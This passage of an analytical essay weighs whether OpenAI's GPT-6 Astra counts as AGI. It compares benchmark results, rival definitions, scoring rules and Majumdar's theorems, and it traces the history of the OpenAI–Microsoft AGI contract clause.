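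Brockman seems to be right if the aim is to compare the model with people. The human players remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and nobody would test a person's intelligence by wiping their memory during a game and leaving them only their notes. OpenAI also says its changes to the harness do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. A harness that contained hints about the games would be different, because some of the skill would then be its author's.

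ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model run its own code. In one maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict how patrols would move. Human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Astra wrote the tools itself, which is still impressive.

Writing before Astra, Todd responded to the claim that models were already intelligent enough for AGI and lacked only the right harness, the software around the model. He argued that if nobody has built that harness, AGI doesn't exist yet. By the same reasoning, a harness is part of the system once it exists. A company could then turn an existing model into an AGI without retraining it, and we would have to specify the harness before saying whether Astra is an AGI.

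### Verdicts under the main definitions

Astra is probably not AGI under OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra scored 41.4% on business workflows and about 65% of the available points on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. Neither figure comes with a human score, so they don't prove that Astra is worse than people at this work. But nobody has shown that it is better at most paid work, much of which is physical. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (The Next Web, 2026) gives a looser OpenAI definition, systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which is too vague to test.

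Nobody has tested whether Astra reaches Competent AGI, the level that Morris and colleagues thought closest to the usual meaning of AGI. That would require comparing it with the median skilled adult across a broad range of tasks. Todd judged that earlier models fell short because they were worse than almost everyone at managing projects that last more than a few days, navigating visually, dealing with people who try to cheat them, and learning from long experience. Astra has probably narrowed the visual gap, since it scored 92.7% at locating items on a screen, compared with Sol's 76.9%. OpenAI's tables include no comparable results for the other three weaknesses.

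The framework by Burnell and colleagues yields no verdict either, because some of its ten faculties still lack good tests. The latest official result on the ten-ability score of Hendrycks and colleagues is still GPT-5's 57%. Astra would surely score higher, but long-term memory could keep it below 100%. Astra can keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. A strict grader might treat this as a workaround for the missing ability and give no points for long-term memory, which would limit the total to 90%.

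ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra learned the games as efficiently as humans do, if efficiency means the number of actions. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize points out that they lack the complexity of the real world, so they don't measure whether Astra can acquire any skill a human can.

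Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* judges GPT-6 Astra to be AGI under criteria the consultancy had already published in August 2025. The criteria are whether a system can teach itself, collaborate and build tools. Forrester finds Astra's tool-building well established and its collaboration present but unreliable. It thinks Astra barely passes on learning, because what the model learns is lost when the run ends.

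Publishing the criteria a year early was good practice, since Forrester couldn't adjust them to suit Astra. But Forrester's first stage of AGI only requires a system to work within a specific domain and under close supervision. Such a system is far from the "highly autonomous" one in OpenAI's charter, and it is hard to see why a system limited to one domain should count as general.

### Older tests and a bet

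The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. They include:

- Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation
- the Lovelace Test, which asks for a creation that the system's designers cannot explain by how they built it
- Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen
- the Employment Test proposed by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, which asks whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do

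Nobody had run the first two on Astra, so for those the comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. The AGI Society concludes that no test for AGI is generally accepted and that several proposed aspects of general intelligence have not been measured for Astra.

The comparison also shows why the achievements of different systems should not be added together. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI put forward a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised it so that a computer could check it. Only the formalisation is therefore evidence about Astra, though the proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build.

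Marcus prefers a list of ten tasks. In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage made it the basis of a bet. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, will pay $20,000 to charity if AI cannot do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus will pay $2,000 if it can. The tasks are:

1. Follow a new film, laugh at the right moments and answer questions about it.
2. Do much the same for a new novel.
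3. Write engaging biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who is not an expert.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
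10. Turn mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Judges will decide, and they may assume about $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks for each task. Engineers may tailor a system somewhat to a task, but ten entirely separate systems would not count. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks and agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

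No judges have ruled on Astra. Marcus wrote in a comment on the launch, which appears in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, that as far as he knew no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. A few days later, according to the news summary *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, he credited Astra with one or two. The best candidates are the fourth task, because of ARC-AGI-3, and the tenth. But the tenth requires success on all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, so one formalised proof is not enough. For the ninth, Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, where the previous record was 240. This is real research, but it improves a known bound without changing how mathematicians think about primes.

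Roytburg presents Marcus and Brundage's list of ten tasks as a practical version of the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which refers to a well-educated adult. But the list is ten months older than that definition, and very few well-educated adults could do one of its tasks, writing an Oscar-winning screenplay. Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks suit ordinary adults, two need experts and four test the limits of the most capable people. Passing takes eight successes, so a system would need at least two from the hardest group. Almost every human would fail, and Forrester fairly objects that some of this looks more like superintelligence. Passing would still be good evidence of AGI.

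### The argument that AGI came earlier

Some researchers think the fuss about Astra came years late. In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the language models of the time with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They wrote that later computers were far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC already had the key property of generality. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is a special task because predicting the next word well requires knowledge of the world, so a model that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of other tasks.

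The analogy works well for breadth, but it depends on minds having a threshold like the one for computers. Theorists can say exactly what makes a computer general because a universal machine can imitate every other machine, given enough memory and time, but nobody has a comparable result for cognitive tasks.

Two early AGI researchers gave Musser different reasons for thinking that current systems fall short. Joscha Bach said that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. People would fail this standard, since it requires learning more efficiently than they do. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. His first complaint would not count against human-level AGI, which requires a system only to match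 people.

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AI was already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). As Johnson explains for the University of California, they consider three increasingly demanding levels of evidence. The first requires only basic conversation and literacy, the second requires expert work in several fields, such as a gold medal at an international olympiad, and the third requires revolutionary discoveries. They think the best language models have reached the first two levels, and they don't require the third of machines because few people ever reach it.

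Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* reproduces some of their evidence. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges identified OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual people as human. Language models also won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped mathematicians prove theorems.

The main reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that "AGI" originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that good results on known tests don't establish it. Much simpler chatbots have passed versions of the Turing test by exploiting gullible judges. Similar behaviour can also have different causes. Pigeons have learned to pick out photographs of people, even photographs they had never seen, but nobody concludes that they can reason about people in general.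 In one experiment, language models often gave news sources the same final ratings as human evaluators, but the models remained confident where there was little evidence and people withheld judgement.

This last finding is the most useful part of the reply because it identifies a failure that matters in practice and that final ratings can hide. Other parts already look outdated. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI's mathematical results as solutions to isolated and sometimes obscure problems, but Astra has since improved part of a bound on large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years. They also described current systems as brittle in new situations, but Astra learned new games more efficiently than most people who finished them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues can still point out that most work is less tidy than these games.

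Their appeal to the original meaning also undermines their argument about inner causes. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which ignores how an agent works inside. Under that definition, different inner causes would matter only because they might lead to failures in untested situations.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about the word

Several of these are factual disagreements about Astra that tests could settle. Researchers could measure whether it retains what it learned a month earlier, how it compares with the median accountant or nurse at the mental parts of their jobs, and whether its performance drops when a task differs from those in its training.

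More testing cannot settle other disagreements, which are about how to use the word "AGI" and would remain even if everyone agreed about the results. Brockman and ARC Prize, for example, accept the same ARC-AGI-3 scores. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on everything a language model can do and still disagree about AGI, because Bach also cares how much data the model needed to learn it. Forrester's definition allows close supervision, which OpenAI's charter rules out. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises Chen and his colleagues for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

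The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that people should look for AGI in real interest rates (rates after inflation). By his rule of thumb, these should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of economic growth that investors expect. Astra's release barely moved them, which suggests that investors didn't expect it to add much growth. They might doubt that Astra is an AGI, or they might think that companies will take years to make use of one.

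Marcus replied that Huang's post offered "no evidence and no definitions", Forrester reports. Marcus's bet with Brundage is better defined. The two disagree strongly about how fast AI will progress, but they agreed in advance on the tasks, the number of successes required and the deadline. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about facts, though the judges will still have to decide what counts as a Pulitzer-worthy book.

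## Why no definition has settled the matter

Philosophers and AI researchers have offered at least five explanations for why people who accept the same test results still disagree about the word "AGI". The human standard may be unclear, ability may have too many dimensions for a single verdict, the word may be vague, people may contest its meaning because they value the term, or generality may make sense only relative to a chosen set of tasks. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. People could specify an unclear standard in more detail or agree on a cutoff for a vague word, but neither would help much if they want the word to mean different things.

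### Which people, with which tools

Almost every definition of AGI compares a machine with people. People differ enormously in ability, and the same person can do much more with training or a good tool, so the comparison has no definite result until a definition specifies which people, with what training and tools. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that the AI companies' definitions could refer to the best human at each task, a human picked at random, an average over everyone, or humanity as a whole. They conclude that human-level intelligence is "neither a neutral target nor a single threshold".

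Suppose a program completes 92% of tax returns correctly. A typical adult manages 40%, a typical accountant 75% on paper and 95% with software, and the best accountant 99%. At least for this one task, the program's 92% is good enough for AGI as Genewein and colleagues use the term. It falls short of "Top human-Expert Dominating AI", Sarma and colleagues' category for systems that equal the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

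The standard also moves. If accountants start using the program, they will do at least as well as it does, so it can no longer outperform people with the latest tools, although it hasn't got any worse. Genewein and colleagues therefore call the human threshold "a moving target".

Aguilera Briones observes that "better than the average human" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort to allow. A longer definition can specify each of these. Morris and colleagues specify adults who have the relevant skill, and Burnell and colleagues would give a sample of adults the same tools as the machine. The unclear human standard therefore explains why one-sentence definitions fail, but not why nobody has agreed on a longer one.

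Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, add that even the choice of species as the standard is arbitrary. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, so they could be the standard instead. But an arbitrary standard can still work well. Nothing in nature makes a metre the right unit of length, and people use it without trouble. Arbitrariness prevents agreement only when people have reasons to prefer different choices.

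### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for many years Meta's leading AI researcher, thinks the human standard fails for a more basic reason. He said on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. He thinks people are specialists who feel general because they cannot see what they are missing.

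*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, gives the full argument that human intelligence is not general. Evolution equipped people for the tasks that mattered to their survival, and they adapt very well within that range but badly or not at all outside it. A definition that calls a machine "general" because it matches people therefore contradicts itself. The paper uses the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. Programs that play far better than he does are not particularly hard to write, so the paper argues that he is good at chess only by human standards.

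Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, so in theory it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people don't have unlimited time, memory or attention, and that within those limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

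Goldfeder and colleagues are more convincing in this exchange. An ordinary laptop is also approximately a Turing machine, and nobody thinks that makes it an AGI. Hassabis's stronger point is that brains evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people invented chess and built the Boeing 747. Human ability evidently extends far beyond the tasks that shaped it. It doesn't extend to everything, but "general" rarely means that; a general hospital, for example, doesn't treat every disease.

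The paper also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged equally over all possible tasks. Suppose someone sees the bits 1, 1, 1 and must predict the next. If every continuation is equally likely, the pattern doesn't help, and either prediction is right half the time. The theorem is correct, but it depends on the equal weights. Solomonoff's method gives more weight to simple patterns, and under such weights some learners do better on average than others. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy would have almost none to spare for each of infinitely many tasks. That would follow if the tasks had nothing in common, but a system that has learned arithmetic can use it in both accounting and physics.

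LeCun's claim is mostly about the word "general". He has also said that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, and a reader of the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* commented that such machines would meet most people's definition of AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the wording of a field's main goal matters, because researchers who believe people are general may aim only to copy them. This may be good advice about what to build, but people can still ask whether a machine has matched the human range of abilities, even if that range covers few of all possible tasks.

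### Many abilities and one verdict

Deciding whether a system is AGI means reducing many abilities to one answer, which can depend on the rule for combining them. Suppose system A scores 95, 95 and 20 on three abilities, and system B scores 65 on each. A ranks higher if the rule is to take the average (70 against 65), but B ranks higher if the rule is to take the lowest score (65 against 20).

| Rule | System A | System B | Nearer to AGI |
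|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 70 | 65 | A |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 57 | 65 | B |
| Harmonic mean (penalises low scores more) | 42 | 65 | B |
| Lowest score | 20 | 65 | B |
| Number of abilities at 90 or above | 2 | 0 | A |

The weights matter too. B also leads on the average if the third ability carries more than 40% of the weight.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, puts most of these rules into one formula:

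score = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on n abilities, and p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. The formula gives the average when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls without limit. Lowering p only from 1 to 0.5 is enough to change the order in the example, putting B ahead by 65 to 64.

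Fourati applied the formula to GPT-5's scores on the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues. The average is 58%, one point above their total, while the geometric mean is 16% and the harmonic mean is 0%. Fourati's preferred measure, which averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, gives 24%.

Much of the difference comes from GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage. A true zero would make the geometric mean zero too, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth. If he had chosen one thousandth, the geometric mean would have doubled to about 31%, with no change in GPT-5. He also considers a model identical to GPT-5 except for a score of 30% on memory storage. Its average would be only 3 points higher, but its geometric mean would be about 55% rather than 16%.

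Fourati favours rules that penalise weaknesses because abilities depend on one another. A person with a poor working memory, for instance, will also reason less well. This is often true, but if poor memory holds back a system's reasoning, its reasoning score should already be lower, so the penalty counts the same weakness twice. Other weaknesses hardly affect the system's other abilities. Johnson reports that Chen and his colleagues cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could barely move, as someone whose physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. The lowest-score rule would place him near the bottom if the list of abilities included motor control.

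People use different rules, sometimes without noticing. The Hendrycks score is an average. Greg Brockman said earlier in 2026 that OpenAI was 70 to 80% of the way to AGI, and that he expected AGI to remain "jagged" but with a "floor" that covers almost any intellectual task on a computer (R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*). This is close to the lowest-score rule, although "almost" allows exceptions.

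A definition could avoid combining scores by requiring a pass in every ability, as Hendrycks and colleagues in effect do by setting AGI at 100%. A system with full marks everywhere scores 100% under every mean, so the choice of mean affects only how close other systems seem to be to AGI. But requiring a pass in everything is still a choice, and a very strict one if the list is long, and someone has to pick the abilities and the pass marks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that anyone can do this without being arbitrary. They argue that if one model of general intelligence gives a system a precise score, another model that is about as plausible will give it a very different one.

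This explanation survives, because the abilities of real systems are so uneven that the choice of rule often matters.

### A vague word

Philosophers have argued since antiquity about a puzzle with two plausible premises and an absurd conclusion:

1. One grain of sand is not a heap.
2. Adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into a heap.
3. Therefore, no number of grains makes a heap.

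"AGI" seems to be vague in the same way as "heap". Vague words can still have clear cases on both sides, with only the cases in between unclear. A pocket calculator clearly isn't an AGI, and a system that matched skilled adults at every kind of mental work, including learning a new job over several months, clearly would be. One could argue that no system could ever be an AGI, because a system that can do one cognitive task isn't one, and learning one more task hardly seems enough to make it one. But the same reasoning would imply that a million grains piled together aren't a heap, so something must be wrong with the second premise.

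The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares the approach to AGI with driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. From the other side of the country, it's clear where you're going and that you haven't arrived. As you get close, the border becomes less clear, and people in the same car may disagree about whether they have arrived. The comparison explains how researchers could work towards AGI for two decades without an exact definition, and why the lack of one became a problem only when systems got good. It also suggests that the exact border may not matter much to the driver unless something else depends on it.

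Vagueness explains less of the dispute than the comparison to driving to the Bay Area implies. People in the same car agree on roughly where the Bay Area is, but Agüera y Arcas and Joscha Bach disagree about what AGI is, because Agüera y Arcas looks for breadth and Bach for efficient learning.

Vagueness is also fairly easy to fix. Many countries treat people as adults from the age of 18, although people mature gradually. Most people accept this because a line is necessary and several nearby ages would work equally well. If vagueness were the only problem with "AGI", a committee could have picked a threshold years ago. Vagueness can make Astra a hard case under a particular definition, but it doesn't explain why there are so many definitions.

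### A contested concept

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as democracy and art. Competent speakers endlessly dispute the proper use of these words, and no amount of evidence resolves the dispute. In a June 2026 paper, Aguilera Briones argues that AGI has several features of such concepts. The term praises as well as describes, because calling a system generally intelligent credits it with an achievement. People can weigh the parts of that achievement differently, and new cases can change how people understand the achievement. Rival users also know that others dispute their use of the term, and they exploit this. Aguilera Briones therefore predicts that further evidence about what AI can do will not, on its own, end the disagreement.

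Calling a system intelligent plausibly praises it as well as describing it. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes intelligence as a "thick" concept, the philosophers' term for one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. Money is also at stake, because whoever sets the definition of AGI decides when a company can announce that AGI has arrived.

Aguilera Briones doesn't claim that AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, and leaves open whether the rivals accept a common exemplar. That condition separates a dispute about one concept from a confusion in which people use one word for several. The human mind is the obvious exemplar for AGI, and Chen and his colleagues treat it as one. But LeCun denies that it is general, and Bach wants a system that learns much better than people do. If the main definitions measure different quantities, as Aguilera Briones argues,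 much of the dispute might disappear once each side used its own word.

Some of the disagreement would remain, because each side wants the term "AGI" and the attention it brings. A company that announced "competent performance on most office tasks" would get less press coverage than one that announced AGI. This is the useful part of Gallie's idea, because it explains why people haven't split the term into several clearer ones.

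People can agree on a procedure for handling a concept even when they dispute its meaning. *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human–computer interaction* (2026) describes how societies reach a working understanding of concepts such as justice. People discuss, negotiate and eventually vote, and they write the result into laws and policies. Judges can then apply the law even though philosophers still disagree about justice.

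Aguilera Briones proposes scoring each definition of AGI on five criteria of fitness for public use, then examining who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies the results, who can check them and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones tried this procedure on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definitions, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. Three did not, and the economic family was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that others still need to test the method. The trial shows where the definitions disagree, but choosing one requires a further step.

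That step requires the parties to accept a result they may not like. Marcus and Brundage did this on a small scale when they agreed on ten tasks and a deadline for their bet. A procedure like theirs can produce a verdict that binds the people who agreed to it, but it can't show that everyone else was using the term "AGI" wrongly.

Some theorists would rather keep the disagreement. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which urges researchers to give up AGI as their main goal, cites the view that disputes about privacy are desirable because they let the concept adapt to new technology. This makes good sense for privacy, which people want to protect in circumstances nobody can foresee. Disagreement is less helpful for judging an announcement that AGI has arrived, because the announcement is informative only if people know what would have made it false.

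### Majumdar's theorems

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to show by mathematics that the search for an absolute definition is hopeless. He writes the claim that agent A is an AGI as

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

Here T is a set of tasks and μ is a probability distribution over them, which determines how often each task comes up. Π measures performance, and B is a budget of resources such as computation, memory and time. To count as an AGI, the agent must satisfy nine axioms. The first, breadth, requires the agent to reach a performance threshold θ with probability at least 1 − δ on a task drawn at random from μ. If δ is 0.1, the agent may fail on one task in ten. The other eight concern adaptation, transfer, combining tasks, robustness, autonomy, tool use, well-calibrated confidence and obeying constraints.

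His relativity theorem states that, for some set of tasks, performance measure and budget, there is an agent that is an AGI under one distribution over the tasks but not under another. To prove this, he picks a task the agent does well and a task it does badly, and uses one distribution that always produces the first task and another that always produces the second. If the threshold lies between the agent's two performances, the agent passes under the first distribution and fails under the second.

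This is enough for breadth, although an agent that faces the same task every time is a strange example of it. The proof is less convincing for the other axioms. The transfer axiom, for example, requires that earlier practice improve performance, and choosing a threshold between two scores doesn't guarantee that. Still, the conclusion is hard to deny, because a system that passes a test of mostly programming problems might fail one of mostly wedding plans.

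Majumdar also shows that an agent's lowest expected performance over all possible distributions equals its performance on its worst task, because one of those distributions produces only that task. Requiring generality under every distribution, rather than a fixed one, is therefore the same as applying the lowest-score rule.

In another theorem, Majumdar shows that if an agent fails any task, moving enough probability to that task will make the agent fail the breadth axiom. He describes the necessary change as arbitrarily small, but his proof uses a change larger than δ. An agent that never fails under the original distribution requires a change that large, so with δ at 0.1, more than a tenth of the probability would have to move. It's hardly surprising that such a substantial change in the test can change the result.

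His undecidability theorem is the most striking. It holds T, μ, Π, B and the axioms fixed and makes these assumptions:

- Every agent and every task has a finite description.
- A program can simulate how an agent behaves on a task from the two descriptions, up to the limits of the budget.
- At least one permitted agent is an AGI and at least one is not.

The theorem then states that no program can always halt and correctly decide, for every agent description, whether that agent is an AGI.

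The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result on the halting problem to every non-trivial question about what programs do. For any program P, we can write an agent that first runs P and, if P halts, behaves exactly like a known AGI. If P never halts, the agent does nothing else. The agent is therefore an AGI exactly when P halts, so a program that could always tell whether an agent is an AGI would also solve the halting problem.

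However, Rice's theorem covers programs that may run for ever, whereas Majumdar's agents must stay within a budget B, which can include a time limit. If B sets a maximum number of steps, an agent can read only a limited amount of input, so it can behave in only finitely many ways. Some finite table then gives the right verdict for each. A program could run the agent on every input it has time to read and look up the verdict, which would make it the kind of certifier that Majumdar's result rules out. Even if nobody knows how to fill in the table, such a program exists, so the result can hold only if B leaves running time open.

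Even where the result holds, it implies very little about any particular system. Like Turing's proof, it rules out only a single method that works for every program, so people can still test an individual AI system. Suppose that the breadth axiom requires a pass rate of 90%, and that testers draw 1,000 tasks at random from an agreed distribution. If the system passes 930, they have good evidence, though not proof, that it meets the requirement, because a system with a true pass rate of exactly 90% would pass 930 or more tasks in fewer than one in 1,000 such tests.

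Majumdar also concludes that an AI system cannot reliably improve itself by certifying that each new version is an AGI. The same reply applies, because the system only needs good evidence about the successor it has built, not a method that works for all possible successors.

The relativity theorem is more useful than the undecidability theorem because it shows that every claim about AGI needs a distribution, meaning a weighted set of tasks. Majumdar goes too far when he calls AGI forecasts that don't specify one "category errors". A forecaster who says "most paid work" has given a rough distribution, and others can ask for more detail. But someone still has to choose the tasks and their weights, and people who want AGI for different purposes have good reasons to choose differently.

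### Moving goalposts

Many people suspect the real obstacle to a definition is bad faith. They say sceptics promise to be impressed by a test, then invent a harder one as soon as a machine passes. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, is supposed to have complained, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". Chess is the usual example, since people considered it a peak of human intellect until a computer mastered it.

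Raising a standard is different from finding out that a test measured the wrong thing. People who play chess brilliantly can also hold a conversation and find their way home, so it was reasonable to expect that a machine would need broad intelligence to beat Kasparov. Deep Blue's victory showed that fast search was enough. Researchers who then stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence had learned something about chess, and could keep the same standard for general intelligence.

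A critic raises the standard by asking for more ability than before. Chen and his colleagues complain that people demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries from machines, though hardly any individual could meet these demands. Anyone who makes them is asking for something closer to superintelligence. One way to detect a raised standard is to apply the new requirement to people. Another is to ask the critic how the machine passed the old test without the ability it was supposed to measure, a question that had a clear answer for Deep Blue.

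*Improving AGI Evaluation* (2025) gives two reasons why research on tests continues even though AI systems do well on the old ones. The systems still can't do a complete human job, and researchers suspect the systems have memorised much of the test material. Neither reason requires a higher standard. The first means that the old tests covered too little of the job, and the second would make the scores misleading. Researchers can check for memorisation by writing new questions of the same difficulty, and if the systems score as well on those, critics should accept the result.

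The ARC-AGI tests have changed twice, partly because models had begun to overfit to their format. *ARC Prize 2025* reports this overfitting for the first two versions, though how much it helped the models could not be measured. The paper also explains why ARC Prize expects to keep making new tests. In December 2024, Chollet said that AGI will be here when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion stays the same when the tests change, so ARC Prize was consistent in declining to call Astra an AGI after it scored 99.9%.

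Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even the most capable AI systems to fail sometimes at tasks that look obvious to us, because their strengths and weaknesses follow a different pattern from ours. They argue that such failures don't by themselves show a lack of general intelligence. People, after all, would fail echolocation tasks that any dolphin finds easy. If they are right, a machine could surpass people at almost everything and still not meet Chollet's criterion for years, because people kept finding easy tasks that it failed. No finite search could show that there were none left. The criterion would be fairer with a limit on the search, such as a year of attempts by a named group, and some allowance for rare failures.

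Definitions of AGI can also become easier to meet. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse those who say AGI has arrived of weakening the original idea, first by equating AGI with good benchmark results and then by redefining it in terms of economically useful work. According to Musser, the field used to move the boundary after each advance so that machines still fell short of it, and now the leading AI companies are trying to remove it.

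The complaint about benchmarks is fair, since the researchers who adopted "AGI" around 2002 wanted to move beyond success at single tasks. The complaint about economics is weaker, because Gubrud had already described AGI in 1997 as a replacement for human workers and soldiers, and Nilsson proposed his Employment Test in 2005, 13 years before OpenAI's charter. People wanted different things from AGI from the start, so there was never a single standard to change.

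### Why AIXI does not supply the line

AIXI has an exact definition that doesn't refer to people, and it has the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure. But knowing the highest possible score isn't enough to decide what lower score should count as AGI. Similarly, a teacher who knows that the maximum on an exam is 100 still has to think about what the exam is for to decide whether the pass mark should be 40 or 70.

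Defining AGI as a fixed share of AIXI's score, say half, would not settle the matter. No one could compute AIXI's score or the candidate system's, and a different reference machine could change which systems pass. Even if both scores were known and everyone agreed on the machine, half would be no more natural a threshold than a third, because nothing special happens to an agent at half the maximum.

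A more sensible proposal would set the line at a typical person's score. That line comes from the person and not from AIXI, so we would again have to say which person, with what training and tools. It might also fail to capture what people mean by AGI, because a program could reach the human score by succeeding in simple mathematical environments and still be unable to do an office job.

Genewein and colleagues don't need a threshold for AGI to discuss how AI might get from AGI to ASI, just as a traveller can plan a route from Paris to Rome without knowing exactly where Paris ends. But people do need one to judge whether a system such as GPT-6 Astra has reached AGI. They mostly want to know about a much smaller set of tasks than all computable environments, and they have to choose those tasks, and decide how good is good enough, for their own reasons.

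## What contracts, laws and forecasts do without an agreed definition

OpenAI and Microsoft had to define AGI because, for several years, Microsoft stood to lose valuable rights once OpenAI achieved it. Lawmakers who want to ban or promote superintelligence also have to define it, and forecasters who predict when AGI will arrive have to define AGI. All of them have chosen definitions for their own purposes, some much more successfully than others.

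### The AGI clause

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed money for computing power and planned to raise it by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's charter already defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but Willison (2026) remarks in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that an agreement like this needs a more concrete definition.

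OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a more concrete criterion for AGI in an unpublished 2023 contract. The Information reported the terms in December 2024, from documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under the contract, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, which came to about $100 billion.

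This is a poor test of general intelligence. A program that only designed successful drugs might be able to earn $100 billion and so pass, while a system that could do any job might fail if rivals sold equally good systems and competition pushed prices down to cost. The test also required a guess about the future, because the systems had only to be capable of generating the profits.

The figure made more sense for the contract's purpose. OpenAI had capped what its early investors could earn, and the test let Microsoft keep its rights until OpenAI had systems that could make enough money to pay those investors in full. Without the test, OpenAI might have declared AGI early and taken back the technology before the investors had earned much from it.

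The clause gave the two companies opposite interests. An early finding that AGI had been achieved would have let OpenAI decide who else could use its technology, while Microsoft was better off with a late finding or none. Each company therefore had a reason to prefer a particular definition, whatever it believed about machine intelligence. OpenAI also had a reason to avoid a dispute over it, because it still needed Microsoft's money and data centres.

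In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified a declaration or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel dealt with the conflict of interest, since neither company would judge its own case, but experts disagree about AGI too. On 27 February 2026 the companies said jointly that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but their statement, as Willison quotes it, doesn't include the definition.

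The 2030 limit had already made the panel's verdict matter less. A finding of AGI at the end of 2027 would have ended Microsoft's access to the research methods three years early, while a finding at the end of 2029 would have ended it only one year early.

Two months after the joint statement, the companies stopped tying their agreement to AGI. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider. Willison and The Verge both take the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

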